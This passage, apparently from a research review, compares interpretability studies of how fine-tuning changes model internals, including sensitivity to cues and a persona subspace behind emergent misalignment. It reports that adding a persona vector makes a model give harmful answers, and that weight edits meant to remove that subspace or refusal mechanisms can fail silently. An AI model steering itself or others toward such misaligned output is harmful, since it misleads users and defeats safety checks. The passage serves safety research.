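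In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues computed a direction at layer 12 by subtracting the pretrained model's average activation from the SFT model's, then added it to the pretrained model. The modified model chose the suggested wrong option on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the SFT model, while a random direction had no such effect. But the modified model also answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 79% for the SFT model, and 45 of the 120 test items shared a question with the items used to compute the direction. The experiment shows that adding the direction can make the pretrained model choose the suggested wrong option, but not that the SFT model follows cues because of that direction.

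The most informative experiment compared two successive stages of training, DPO and the reinforcement learning that followed it. The later stage made models more sensitive to cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the experimenters swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints in the six layers just before the first head that attends mainly to the suggested option. Everything else in each model stayed as it was. They measured

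M = (sensitivity after the swap − sensitivity before) / (other model's sensitivity − sensitivity before)

so M is 1 if the model becomes exactly as sensitive as the other checkpoint. It was 0.61 to 0.73, in both model families and whichever checkpoint received the other's attention.

The experimenters had required in advance that these six layers have more than twice the effect of any control set. Tulu did not meet this requirement, because some random sets of layers had just as large an effect, with M between 0.63 and 0.74. All of those sets included layer 17, which contains another important head of the circuit. In a second round of controls that excluded layer 17, M stayed below 0.3 for all 20 random sets in each family. This supports the main finding, but the experimenters designed the second round after seeing the results of the first.

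Changing attention only in the heads that attend to the suggested option had no useful effect in Tulu and moved OLMo less than halfway, so most of the change seems to lie upstream of those heads. This is stronger evidence about upstream causes than most studies offer, because the swaps worked both ways between the models. However, it concerns attention patterns, which determine where information moves but don't specify the direction that carries it.

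### A persona subspace put to new use

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether this effect depends on directions that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already had before fine-tuning.

Nadaf had the model process the same response twice, with the speaker described in the system prompt as reckless in one case and cautious in the other. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. For each of four fields, such as medicine and code, the four most important directions of difference formed a subspace. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008.

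In the main experiment, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge model rated as misaligned from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank gave 27.5%.

Like the random controls for amnesic probing, the random subspace matched the number of dimensions but not the size of the edit. The projection also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, and its score for giving bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model fine-tuned on harmless data still learned its task under the same projection, so training as a whole had not failed. But Nadaf doesn't treat either score as independent evidence, because both come from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

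Projecting the subspace out of a model only after fine-tuning had a much smaller effect. It removed 36% of the misaligned answers (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while projecting out a random subspace removed none. Blocking the subspace during training shows that the model doesn't learn the misbehavior without it, whereas removing it afterwards shows how much the finished model depends on it. The remaining misaligned answers may arise through other routes, or an edit at that stage may be too weak to prevent them.

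Adding the subspace's direction to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, more than fine-tuning did, while a random vector of the same length produced none. This suggests that the later layers could already turn this persona into harmful answers before fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning mainly changed the subspace's upstream role, meaning what activates it. Three models fine-tuned on different fields had shifted their activations in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. That fits this reading, but it doesn't by itself show that the shared shift lies inside the persona subspace.

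Editing the weights to remove the subspace didn't work either. Nadaf projected it out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, but the same dose of the persona vector still triggered misalignment. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. As in the refusal experiments, checking only whether the edit was present in the weights would have given a false impression of the model's behavior.

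### Interchange scores across training

Few experimenters have compared interchange scores at different stages of training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares them for the carried digit in addition, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after SFT and after the final reinforcement learning. Probes read the carry well in both checkpoints, but DAS rarely controlled it, succeeding on 1.6% of pairs after SFT and 12.5% after reinforcement learning.

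The experimenter chose problems in which a changed carry should alter only one digit of the answer, so a swap that also changed a second digit counted as a failure. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a difference this large between their scores would arise about 3% of the time by Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as independent. But each score comes from a separate search, so the higher one may reflect a luckier search rather than a stronger role for the carry.

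Another experiment suggests why swaps at one site might fail. These models write out their working, and the experimenter blocked the final checkpoint's attention to the written step that uses a carry. This changed the relevant digit hardly more often than blocking a random step did. Blocking both that step and the previous one, which usually states the carry, changed the digit clearly more often than blocking a random pair. The model could evidently recover the carry from nearby text, and a swap inside the network may not change that copy.

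The experimenter also gave each checkpoint the working that another had written. Accuracy depended mainly on which checkpoint wrote the working and hardly on which one read it. This resembles the upstream case in swaps between two models, except that the swapped value is text. Later training had improved the model's written working more than its ability to use it.

*Circuit Condensation* reports a much larger rise in IIA. Its method trains a model to do a task through fewer connections. Each round removes the connections that seem to matter least, then trains a LoRA adapter until the remaining ones reproduce the original model's outputs. For the task with Mary and John at the store, this left GPT-2 with about 58 of its 2,041 connections.

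The experimenter then swapped the variables in Wang and colleagues' algorithm, using the same mapping in every network:

| Network | IIA, name to output | IIA, name to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.995 | 0.645 |
| Original weights, connections pruned | 0.985 | 0.735 |
| Trained weights, connections pruned | 0.995 | 0.930 |

Swapping random heads never scored above 0.04 for the intermediate variable, so the scores depend on which heads are chosen. But pruning without training accounts for about a third of the rise. The trained circuit is also smaller than the untrained one, which may affect the scores. When the experimenter cut the untrained circuit to the same size, it could no longer do the task in two of three runs. In the third, it scored 0.845, compared with 0.965 for the trained circuit.

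The rise in IIA from 0.645 to 0.930 doesn't show that the heads took on a clearer role. In the unmodified model, other connections carry information from the base input, and some of that information may counteract the swap. Pruning removes these connections, so IIA can rise even if the heads do exactly what they did before. Separating the effect of pruning from a change in the heads would require testing the trained weights with all connections open.

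### Which tests are missing

The table lists what each study's main experiments covered. Here, "upstream test" means any test of what sets the values, including swaps between models.

| Study | What it tested | Frozen test | Refit test | Upstream test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Attention heads and their mechanism | Yes | Yes | One-way swaps between models |
| Du and colleagues, truth | A direction | Yes | Yes | Old probe only |
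| Du and colleagues, refusal | A direction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | MLP units | Yes | No | Activations and their causes measured |
| Glass and colleagues | A direction, edited in the weights | No | No | Weights measured |
| Gupta and colleagues | Attention heads and layers | Yes | Partly | Two-way swaps between models |
| Nadaf | A subspace | Yes | No | Shifts in activations measured |
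| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | A learned subspace | No | Yes | Probes only |
| *Circuit Condensation* | Attention heads | Yes | Yes | No |

Only two of the eight studies, the ones on entity tracking and cue-following, use an intervention for each of the three kinds of test, and some of their tests are partial. Both study model components rather than single directions. The truth experiment comes closest to doing this for a single direction, but its upstream evidence comes from a probe rather than an intervention. None of the eight studies swapped the value along one fixed direction between inputs in both the original and the fine-tuned model.

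The truth-direction results don't show whether the direction kept its role or only its ability to change the answer when added. The added vector might work through a route that the model doesn't use for ordinary true and false statements. If adding the refusal direction fails to cause refusal in the Instruct model, that could mean that the role has moved, that the activations have changed scale, or that refusal now needs a stronger signal. When refusal returns after a weight edit, even the location of the new mechanism is unknown, because neither frozen nor refit tests have been run.

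The studies also can't show how often fine-tuning preserves a direction's role. Each covers one or a few behaviors, mostly in models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and they use different criteria for whether a role is preserved. Their results also lack a common scale, since they include keeping 88% of a model's accuracy, matching a steering effect to within 0.04, and moving 61% of a difference between checkpoints.

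The most useful missing experiment would swap only the value along the original model's truth direction, first within the original and post-trained models and then between them. It could use the 238 pairs of true and false statements about cities for which Du's group has already copied whole states within and between these models. Comparing the effect of the swap with that of copying the whole state would show how much of the models' normal response to these statements passes through that direction, and whether post-training changed it.
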